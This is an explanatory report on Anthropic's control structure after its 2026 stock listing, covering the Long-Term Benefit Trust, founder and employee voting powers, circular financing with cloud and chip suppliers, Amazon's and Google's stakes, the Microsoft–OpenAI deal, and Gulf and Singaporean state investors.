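Anthropic presented the trust in 2023 as an experiment in keeping a commercial company to its mission. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic and to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so shareholders don't vote on them.

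The trust has five seats, of which four had occupants in late October 2026:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative; once a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities |
| Richard Fontaine | Heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve; joined in June 2026 |
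| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security; joined in October 2026 |

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, did, but he left in 2024. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and is the second director there, after Zico Kolter, without a vote on the company's board. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That matters most for the distant future, because he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

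Trustees choose directors, can remove them, and give advice, but they do not approve new models. The prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. That notice would give the trust's directors time to block the step.

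Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. If the trust does so through its directors, its influence depends on how well they follow events inside the company and how willing they are to confront management. The trust could dismiss directors who would not act, but that takes time, and a decision to release a model may take only days.

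Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on whether to halt a release. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, since a committee of its Foundation can halt a release.

The trust has been slow to use its one clear power, naming directors. It named its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty more than four months later, as Anthropic prepared the largest share sale in history. Although a careful search can take that long, the delay left the trust without a working majority on the board while the company was rewriting its charter.

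### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

Anthropic has acknowledged since 2023 that a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The charter that loops examined contained no such mechanism. It allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. So loops inferred that the power to override the trust was in the trust agreement, which was private.

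Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The founders, who normally act by majority, cannot do so alone, because their 50.1% applies to general votes and Class T's right to elect directors is separate from those. The employees take part through Class E, which Popular AI describes as voting on "specified protections".

If that reading is right, outside investors have no part in the decision. A cloud company could not use a large holding of Class N shares to abolish the trust, and a hedge fund could not buy the power to do so. The override also offers some protection if the trust is run badly, for instance if the trustees kept choosing one another's friends.

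The trust has an obvious weakness, because the people it is supposed to restrain are half of the coalition that can remove the restraint. They would need to persuade the other half, but that might be easy, judging by OpenAI, where nearly all employees backed Sam Altman against the board in November 2023. Support on that scale would meet almost any threshold a company might set in its rules.

Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo. This rule could weaken staff opposition, because a researcher who resigns in protest over safety and joins a rival loses a vote that might have protected the trust, while colleagues who agree with management keep theirs.

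### What the listing made public

Until October 2026, outsiders had to accept much of this on trust. loops had called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Bilanz was still calling the trust opaque on 22 October. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. Rijo's inventory of them makes it possible to check what came out:

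| Document | In the October filing |
|---|---|
| Charter and bylaws | Yes |
| Trust agreement | Yes |
| Founder agreement | Yes |
| Investors' rights agreement | Yes |
| Stockholders' agreement | Yes |
| Proxies over two charities' shares | Yes |
| Voting agreement that loops asked for | Not listed under that name |
| Financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom | Yes, with large parts blacked out |

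Outsiders can now read the rules that bind the trustees, because securities law requires a company going public to file its important contracts. This is an improvement, but the trust has no general duty to report on its own work, so outsiders may never learn what advice the trustees gave or whether Anthropic followed it.

Anthropic redacted less about the trust than about its suppliers' contracts. For example, it withheld chip prices and the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's funding. Those targets could put pressure on the company that readers cannot see in the published voting rules.

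### Whether the design protects costly safety decisions

Suppose Anthropic holds back a profitable model for six months because its safety tests are inconclusive, and the share price falls by a third. At an ordinary listed company, angry investors could nominate their own board candidates, or a rival could buy a majority of the shares. Neither would work at Anthropic, because even if every Class A holder voted against management, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%, and winning would give them only three board seats. The extra votes are meant to protect founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The design serves that narrow purpose about as well as company law allows.

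But the founders' votes let them override shareholders on reckless decisions, such as releasing a model too early, as well as on cautious ones. How well the arrangement works depends on whether the founders are, as the prospectus describes them, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. The trust is the main check on them, and they helped choose its first members. Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

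Some critics worry about the opposite problem, guardians whom nobody can remove. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The two later fought over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the directors "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to Unilever. Anthropic's override partly addresses this problem, but it worries people who want a stronger trust, because a guardian that insiders can dismiss may fail to restrain them. No wording can fully satisfy both groups, since a guardian that insiders cannot dismiss may harm the company through bad judgement.

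Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that a duty to consider other people's interests does much by itself. In 2020 he and his colleague Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors have strong incentives to favour shareholders, because their pay and careers depend on them, and little reason to help anyone else at shareholders' expense. In November he and Frazier (2026) discussed Anthropic's case in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, including what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

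Anthropic's structure addresses part of Tallarita's earlier argument. Trustees with no financial stake in the company choose four directors, so those directors need not please shareholders to keep their seats. The structure does less about the incentives of executives and staff, who decide how to train and test a model and when to recommend its release. Many of them own shares.

Voting rules also don't remove the pressure to compete. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He concludes that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Founders who believe this may choose to move fast even if no shareholder pushes them to.

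The share price determines what employees' stock is worth and how easily Anthropic can recruit people whom other laboratories also want. Investors without votes can still sell their shares, and if enough of them do, employees lose money. Class E gives employees a say over the trust. They would not necessarily vote in their own financial interest, and many may have joined Anthropic because of its mission, but OpenAI's public mission did not keep its staff from siding with Altman.

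The founders' pledges weaken this pressure but don't remove it. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, up $5.91, which added about $1.4 billion to the value of each founder's holding. Under the pledge, about $1.1 billion of that would eventually go to others. This reduces a founder's personal interest in the share price by four fifths, but a founder who cares about the causes that will receive the money still has a reason to want a higher price.

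## Cloud and chip companies as investors, suppliers and rivals

Seven companies bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed. According to Anthropic, they were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. All seven supply computing or the parts that go into it, as does Amazon, which owns more of Anthropic than any of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

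When a cloud company makes a strategic investment in an AI company, it usually gives cash or computing credit in return for a stake. The AI company spends much of the money on renting computers from the investor. The investor also resells the AI company's models to its cloud customers and keeps a fee, and its stake gains value if the AI company grows. Critics call this circular financing because part of the money returns to the investor.

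### One dollar through the loop

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in an AI company, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's computers. Those computers cost the cloud company 60 cents to run. The AI company uses them to serve a customer who pays $1.50 through the cloud company's marketplace, an online shop where customers can add other firms' software to their cloud bill. The cloud company keeps 16% of the price, or 24 cents. Later, new investors pay 50% more for the AI company's shares than the cloud company did.

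| Step | Cloud company books | AI company books |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company invests $1 | A stake worth $1 | $1 of cash, but no revenue |
| AI company buys $1 of computing | $1 of revenue, $0.60 of cost | $1 of cost |
| Customer pays $1.50 through the marketplace | $0.24 of revenue | $1.50 of revenue, $0.24 of cost |
| Share price rises by half | $0.50 gain on its stake | Nothing if the stake is in shares, a loss if it is in convertible notes |

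The cloud company has $1.24 of revenue and an operating profit of 64 cents, plus the 50-cent gain. The AI company has $1.50 of revenue and, if the stake is in shares, a profit of 26 cents. Only the customer's $1.50 came from outside the two companies to pay for a product.

Without that customer, the cloud company would still report $1 of revenue and a profit of 40 cents, while the AI company would report a loss of $1. If the AI company then failed, the cloud company would write off its $1 stake. Overall, it would have lost 60 cents, the amount it spent on running the computers. Circular financing can therefore let an investor report a profit years before it reports the loss.

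AI companies disagree about how to account for the third step. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace fee as a selling cost, according to Reuters, as relayed in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). OpenAI has told its investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it sets the price and delivers the service, so accounting rules treat it as the seller. Counting only what the AI company keeps would cut its revenue in the example to $1.26 and leave its profit at 26 cents. The dispute therefore affects comparisons of the two companies' revenue, but not whether either makes money.

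### When the loop is sound and when it is fragile

Circular financing is sound if outside customers eventually pay for the computing. If each purchase depends on another investment, the arrangement is fragile because a fall in the AI company's valuation could cut off its funding and, at the same time, reduce its supplier's sales and the value of the supplier's stake.

Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs with revenue from customers. It spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had reserved in advance. The operating loss that Rijo reports for the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of revenue, so customers were covering nearly all of Anthropic's costs.

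Suppliers have also invested far less in Anthropic than it has promised to pay them. Its minimum commitments to Google, Microsoft and Broadcom alone total about $294 billion, more than eleven times what all seven suppliers paid for their shares at the listing. Most of that money will have to come from customers, lenders or other investors. If customers spend less than Anthropic expects, the suppliers could lose sales as well as part of their investment.

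Broadcom, which designs chips, is the most exposed to such a shortfall. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent, in effect lending Anthropic the rent. Rijo found in the filed contract that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. On those terms, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

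Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic could not pay its bills, Broadcom could lose money as landlord, lender, guarantor and shareholder.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

When Anthropic listed, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Together they had invested roughly $51 billion, so their paper gain was about $260 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

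These percentages are based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding immediately after the offering. The founders' 1.68 billion shares are 12.7% of that total, so Amazon owns more of Anthropic than its seven founders combined. After the banks bought their extra shares, Amazon's stake fell to about 14.5% and Google's to about 13.3%.

Amazon, which began investing in Anthropic in 2023, can still acquire many more shares without further payment, because it holds convertible notes with a principal of $6.2 billion. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At $83 a share, this claim was worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the principal.

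The notes can convert into shares only while Amazon's stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic, a limit Amazon chose not to waive for the listing. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing, and those for the remaining 1.55 billion cannot convert yet. If all of the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%. Amazon can hold 14.6% under a 12% limit probably because the limit is measured against a larger total that includes shares not yet issued. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of a total of about 16.1 billion.

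The rest of the notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit, which new share issues create. If Anthropic issued another billion shares, for example, Amazon could convert notes into at least 120 million more shares. Amazon's percentage stake could then fall less than other shareholders' stakes.

The gains have already improved the investors' accounts. Lichtenberg notes that Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings, mainly Anthropic, between January and September 2026. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after a funding round.

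Such gains were partly guesswork while Anthropic was private. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that, on 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some gap is normal because the companies measure from different positions, but neither filing explains a difference of $15.7 billion. Anthropic's shares are now listed, so both companies can refer to the same market price.

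### What the other suppliers bought

Google bought its part of the private placement by exercising an option from an earlier agreement. Anthropic owed no underwriting fee on any of the seven purchases:

| Buyer | Paid in the placement | Place in Anthropic's computing supply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud and chips, at least $121.3 billion through July 2033 |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Chips |
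| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips, under an agreement of July 2026 |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leased chips, about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud, at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Memory for AI chips |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufacture of chips |

Together the buyers received 2.4% of Anthropic. Their new shares would give them little influence over the company even if the shares carried voting rights, so their supply contracts probably give them more.

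### Selling Claude through rivals' shops

Many customers buy Claude through accounts they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Lichtenberg, these sales' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share at 48% for the first half of the year. Together with Anthropic's published revenue, these figures imply that the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter. Direct sales therefore grew faster than sales through the cloud companies that quarter, though a single quarter is too short to establish a trend.

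The 16% fee in the example above is close to what Anthropic paid in 2025. Its sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion that year, and Reuters calculated that the two companies kept $351 million, or about 16%.

*Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, the firms that sell Claude on its behalf, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If the cloud companies had received all of that, they would have kept about 35 cents of each dollar spent through their marketplaces. Their fees may have risen steeply, but it is more likely that the total includes payments to other kinds of partner.

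A cloud company can therefore earn money from one Claude customer in several ways. It collects a fee on the sale, rent if Anthropic runs the model on its computers, and part of any rise in Anthropic's value. This gives it a reason to promote Claude even though it has its own competing model.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began with a $1 billion investment in 2019. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. Each company also paid the other a share of certain revenue. Press reports put OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue.

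Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached it. The board could in principle have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models just as they arrived. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. That definition would have made it much harder for the board to declare AGI on scientific grounds alone.

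The companies have since loosened the partnership in stages:

| Terms | Exclusivity | Revenue share | Microsoft's access to models | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud | Payments in both directions | Exclusive licence | OpenAI's board decides, and the licence excludes AGI |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets first refusal on new computing capacity | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
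| October 2025 | First refusal ends, but developers' access to the models stays exclusive to Azure | OpenAI pays until it reaches AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | An independent panel must confirm AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI can sell through any cloud | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft pays nothing | Through 2032, no longer exclusive | No effect on payments |

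In October 2025, OpenAI gained some independence from Microsoft by committing to spend $250 billion on Azure, according to Chambers in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership*. The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, so it could now build a direct competitor to OpenAI while owning about 27% of the company.

Microsoft's exclusive sales right lasted another six months. Meanwhile, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave up the right and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive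 AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and new products generally reach Azure first. OpenAI's payments continue at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer and writer Willison (2026) read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. As recently as February, the companies had said the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged.

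Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped owing a revenue share once a panel confirmed AGI. Now it must pay until 2030 or until it reaches the cap, whichever comes first. The new terms cost OpenAI more if AGI arrives soon and less if it arrives late. If the rate were 20% and the cap $30 billion, for example, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $150 billion of revenue covered by the agreement, and would owe no share of later revenue.

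Microsoft now benefits mainly as a large shareholder, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. It has less power over where OpenAI sells its models, but it still has a licence to them, receives a share of OpenAI's revenue and has OpenAI as a very large Azure customer.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia sells its chips mostly to cloud companies, which rent them out, so money it invests in an AI company often returns to it through a cloud company. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment. The Nvidia investment that OpenAI announced the following February was $30 billion. Nvidia's $10 billion purchase in Anthropic's placement equals the maximum it had earlier promised to invest.

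Chip suppliers that invest in AI companies usually take shares in their customers, but in October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, offered its own shares to OpenAI as part of a chip deal. It gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in stages, as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the full warrant would be worth about $96 billion.

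The warrant works like a discount on AMD's chips, paid in AMD shares, so AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. If investors bid up AMD's shares because OpenAI is buying its chips, the discount grows, even before OpenAI's customers have paid for any of the computing. With Anthropic, AMD took the usual approach of investing in its customer, promising up to $5.0 billion alongside the supply agreement.

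### Influence without votes

A supplier that invests in a frontier AI company without getting voting rights or a board seat can still decide how much computing to offer, and to whom. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". If this leaves a frontier AI company short of chips, it has to delay training or limit how much its customers can use.

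The large cloud companies could withstand losing Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic's commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year, which is roughly 4% of Alphabet's revenue but almost a quarter of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Smaller suppliers are less able to withstand such a loss. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's contract with Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, runs at 39% of Akamai's revenue, and its contract with Nscale, a data-centre company, at about 23 times Nscale's revenue.

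Cloud companies also gain leverage from distributing AI companies' models, because they can promote their own models in the same marketplaces. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, so a dispute with either could have delayed money that customers were willing to pay.

Cloud companies that sell Claude on their own platforms can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms there. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that insight into its operations could help their competing products. For example, a cloud company that knows what a large customer pays for Claude can price its own model slightly lower.

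Owning part of a rival can also make a company less eager to undercut it. If Google wins a customer who would have earned Anthropic $1 of profit, Google's share of Anthropic's profit, through its 13.4% stake, falls by about 13 cents. Google may also lose rent and marketplace fees. Customers could therefore pay more than if Google had no stake, even if Google never tried to influence Anthropic.

The prospectus describes the main commercial terms with Amazon and Google among the risk factors and contracts, where investors may not think to look. Its sections on major holders and related parties leave out both companies because, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, those sections cover people and companies with voting shares.

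AI companies reply that several competing partners limit their dependence on any one. Anthropic presents its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as an advantage because it believes no single organisation could easily match their combined reach among existing customers. It also buys several kinds of chip. If one cloud raised its prices or favoured its own model, Anthropic could place new orders with another.

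OpenAI's experience supports this argument. Microsoft gave up exclusivity after OpenAI had found other willing suppliers, and Amazon was offering $50 billion as well as chips. But the freedom to switch suppliers applies mainly to new orders. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum sums through 2033 and 2036, "regardless of actual usage", so it cannot move those purchases elsewhere if it becomes unhappy with either. Having three partners also gives little protection against a problem they share, such as a shortage of chips or an interest in promoting their own models.

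### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its powers to demand documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had acquired sensitive technical and business information, as well as rights to revenue, consultation and, in some cases, exclusivity. The AI companies had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

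The FTC's staff warned that such terms could make it harder for AI companies to switch clouds and for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The FTC also opened a broader investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud and AI businesses.

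Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships under its merger rules and decided in each case that it could not investigate further:

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic |
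| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not gained control |

The reason in Amazon's case would be hard to apply again to a company that now earns $17.0 billion a quarter. In Microsoft's case, the CMA took into account that OpenAI had recently come to rely less on Microsoft for computing, which supports the companies' argument about having several partners. But the CMA decided only that the partnership did not count as a merger, and added that this was not a clean bill of health.

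That limit matters for non-voting stakes in general. American rules require companies to notify the authorities before buying large amounts of voting shares, but not before buying non-voting shares. Merger reviews focus on whether an investor has gained control or influence over a company, so they can miss a supplier whose leverage comes mostly from long contracts. Authorities can still challenge those contracts under ordinary competition law, but they would have to show that the terms harm competition, which is difficult while the AI company is growing quickly and adding suppliers.

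## Sovereign wealth funds and other state money

Chip and cloud companies usually invest in frontier AI companies that also buy from them. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, can pay cash for shares without having anything to sell. Abu Dhabi invests in AI mainly through MGX, which the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up in 2024. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so some people doubt that its motives are purely financial.

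### Why AI companies want this money

State funds are large enough to matter to a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year. With 1% of its assets, a $1 trillion fund can invest $10 billion in one company, twice the size of a $5 billion venture fund. State funds can also wait longer for returns, because most sovereign funds have no closing date, whereas a venture fund normally has to return its investors' money after about ten years. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, plans to remain an Anthropic shareholder after the company goes public, according to *'IPO and beyond'* (Chong, 2026).

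A patient investor may still care a lot about sales. When GIC helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 round, GIC's head of private equity, Choo Yong Cheen, called the company "the clear category leader in enterprise AI".

In October 2026, OpenAI was asking UAE funds and the asset manager BlackRock for $30 billion, a sum few other investors can provide. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, contrasted this with Europe's €30 billion AI programme, of which about €1 billion had been committed.

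Abu Dhabi's MGX raised nearly $50 billion for an AI fund, relying on outside investors for the first time, as Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. It is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. An investment by MGX may therefore include private money that the emirate manages but does not own.

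### Four routes into an AI company

A state fund's rights depend heavily on the route its money takes:

| Route | What the state fund holds | Rights it usually has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct shares | Part of the AI company | Economic rights, often votes, sometimes financial information or a board seat | GIC in Anthropic |
| Stake in another fund | Part of that fund's profits | None in the AI company, and sometimes a say over the fund's largest deals | Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi in SoftBank's first Vision Fund |
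| Special-purpose vehicle | All or part of a company that exists to hold one investment | Whatever rights the shares carry, which the vehicle's manager exercises | A Mubadala company that bought Anthropic shares in 2024 |
| Joint data-centre project | Part of the buildings, equipment and rent | Votes or vetoes within the project | MGX in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture |

Investing through another fund puts a manager between the state and the company, but a large enough investor can still influence the manager. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and Mubadala together promised $60 billion of the roughly $100 billion in SoftBank's first Vision Fund. In 2018, according to press reports, both resisted SoftBank's plan to spend $16 billion on a majority stake in the office company WeWork. SoftBank invested $2 billion instead.

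A state can gain power from a data-centre project that it would not get from owning shares, especially if the site is on its own territory. MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025 to launch Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Four months later, G42 agreed to build a related site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. MGX is one of several investors in the American project and is subject to American law there, whereas in Abu Dhabi the state also controls the land, the electricity and the police.

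### Who holds what

Companies often name the investors in a round without saying how much each paid. The table therefore gives a percentage only for GIC:

| Investor | Company | What is known | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Co-led the February 2026 round and joined the May round; reported gain of $20 billion | November 2026 |
| MGX | OpenAI | Existing investor; reportedly part of the group expected to invest most in the latest round | November 2026 |
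| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Investor, amount undisclosed | June 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic | Joined the February 2026 round, and reportedly the May round | May 2026 |
| QIA | xAI | Joined the round that closed in January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Humain, an AI company that PIF owns | xAI | Announced a $3 billion investment, which became SpaceX shares | February 2026 |
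| PIF (Saudi Arabia) | OpenAI | Reported talks, no confirmed holding | 2025 |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | About 1%, after investing more than $4.5 billion | October 2026 |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined the February and May 2026 rounds | May 2026 |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Joined the December 2024 round | December 2024 |

Anthropic (2026) named MGX, QIA, GIC and Temasek among the investors in its $30 billion February round. In May, its list of "significant investors" included all of them except QIA. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA had invested again. Both accounts could be true if QIA's investment was too small to count as significant.

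The figures for GIC come from The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). At the offer price, 1% of Anthropic was worth about $11 billion based on outstanding shares, or $15 billion fully diluted. Both are at least twice what GIC paid. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) describes the fund as a leading backer, but Amazon owns more than fourteen times as much of the company. The figure for MGX, from Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, is a gain in value, so it does not show how large MGX's stake is.

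OpenAI's state investors are harder to list in full because the company has not filed a public prospectus. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors*, reported talks with PIF, but this does not establish that PIF invested. The UAE's part in the November 2026 round is better supported, though still unconfirmed. On 6 November, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* relayed a report that a UAE group including MGX had promised billions of dollars and would probably be the largest investor. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were discussing hundreds of millions each. None of these accounts gives MGX's own share.

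### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic first had to decide whether to accept Gulf money when administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX were selling its Anthropic shares to repay customers. FTX had bought the shares for $500 million in 2021 and collapsed the following year. By early 2024, when the sale was under way, the stake was 7.84%, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*.

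Several sovereign funds were possible buyers. The Block, citing unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, reported that Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia and that its executives cited national security. Anthropic's founders did not run the sale but had the right to reject a buyer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

The largest buyer in the first part of the sale was a Mubadala company, which paid about $500 million. Anthropic had therefore distinguished between two Gulf monarchies rather than refusing money from all authoritarian states. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought another $50 million of shares and valued them at about $3 billion in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If the Mubadala company had kept all its shares, they would be worth about $30 billion at the same multiple of 60.

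In July 2025, the magazine WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He accepted that the investments would enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

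Soon after the memo, in September 2025, QIA and GIC joined Anthropic's $13 billion round, and MGX helped lead the next round in February 2026. Anthropic did not name PIF or Humain among the investors in its 2026 rounds, so its reported refusal of Saudi money may still have been in force.

Anthropic can no longer enforce such a refusal in the same way, because since the listing any state fund can buy Class A shares without asking it. Such purchases should become easier to trace, because large investment managers must report their holdings of American listed shares every quarter.

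### Passive money and foreign data centres

Amodei had argued in 2024 that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as a retreat from the company's ethical claims. Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing between owning part of an AI company and having the means to build or run powerful AI.

Amodei opposed large training clusters in the Gulf but accepted investments that were "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". He expected AI to become a source of military power, and a government with a large cluster of AI chips on its soil might seize the chips, copy a model stored there, or threaten to cut off the computing. A shareholder would have no chips to seize, and the American government could freeze its shares if relations broke down, so physical control would favour the United States.

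The second part of his argument was about competition. He would have preferred the leading AI companies to all refuse Gulf money, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each gained an advantage by moving closer to Gulf governments. But he thought that once others had taken the money, refusing it would weaken Anthropic without stopping the practice. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) notes that the business leaders who accompanied President Trump to the region that May included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang but nobody from Anthropic.

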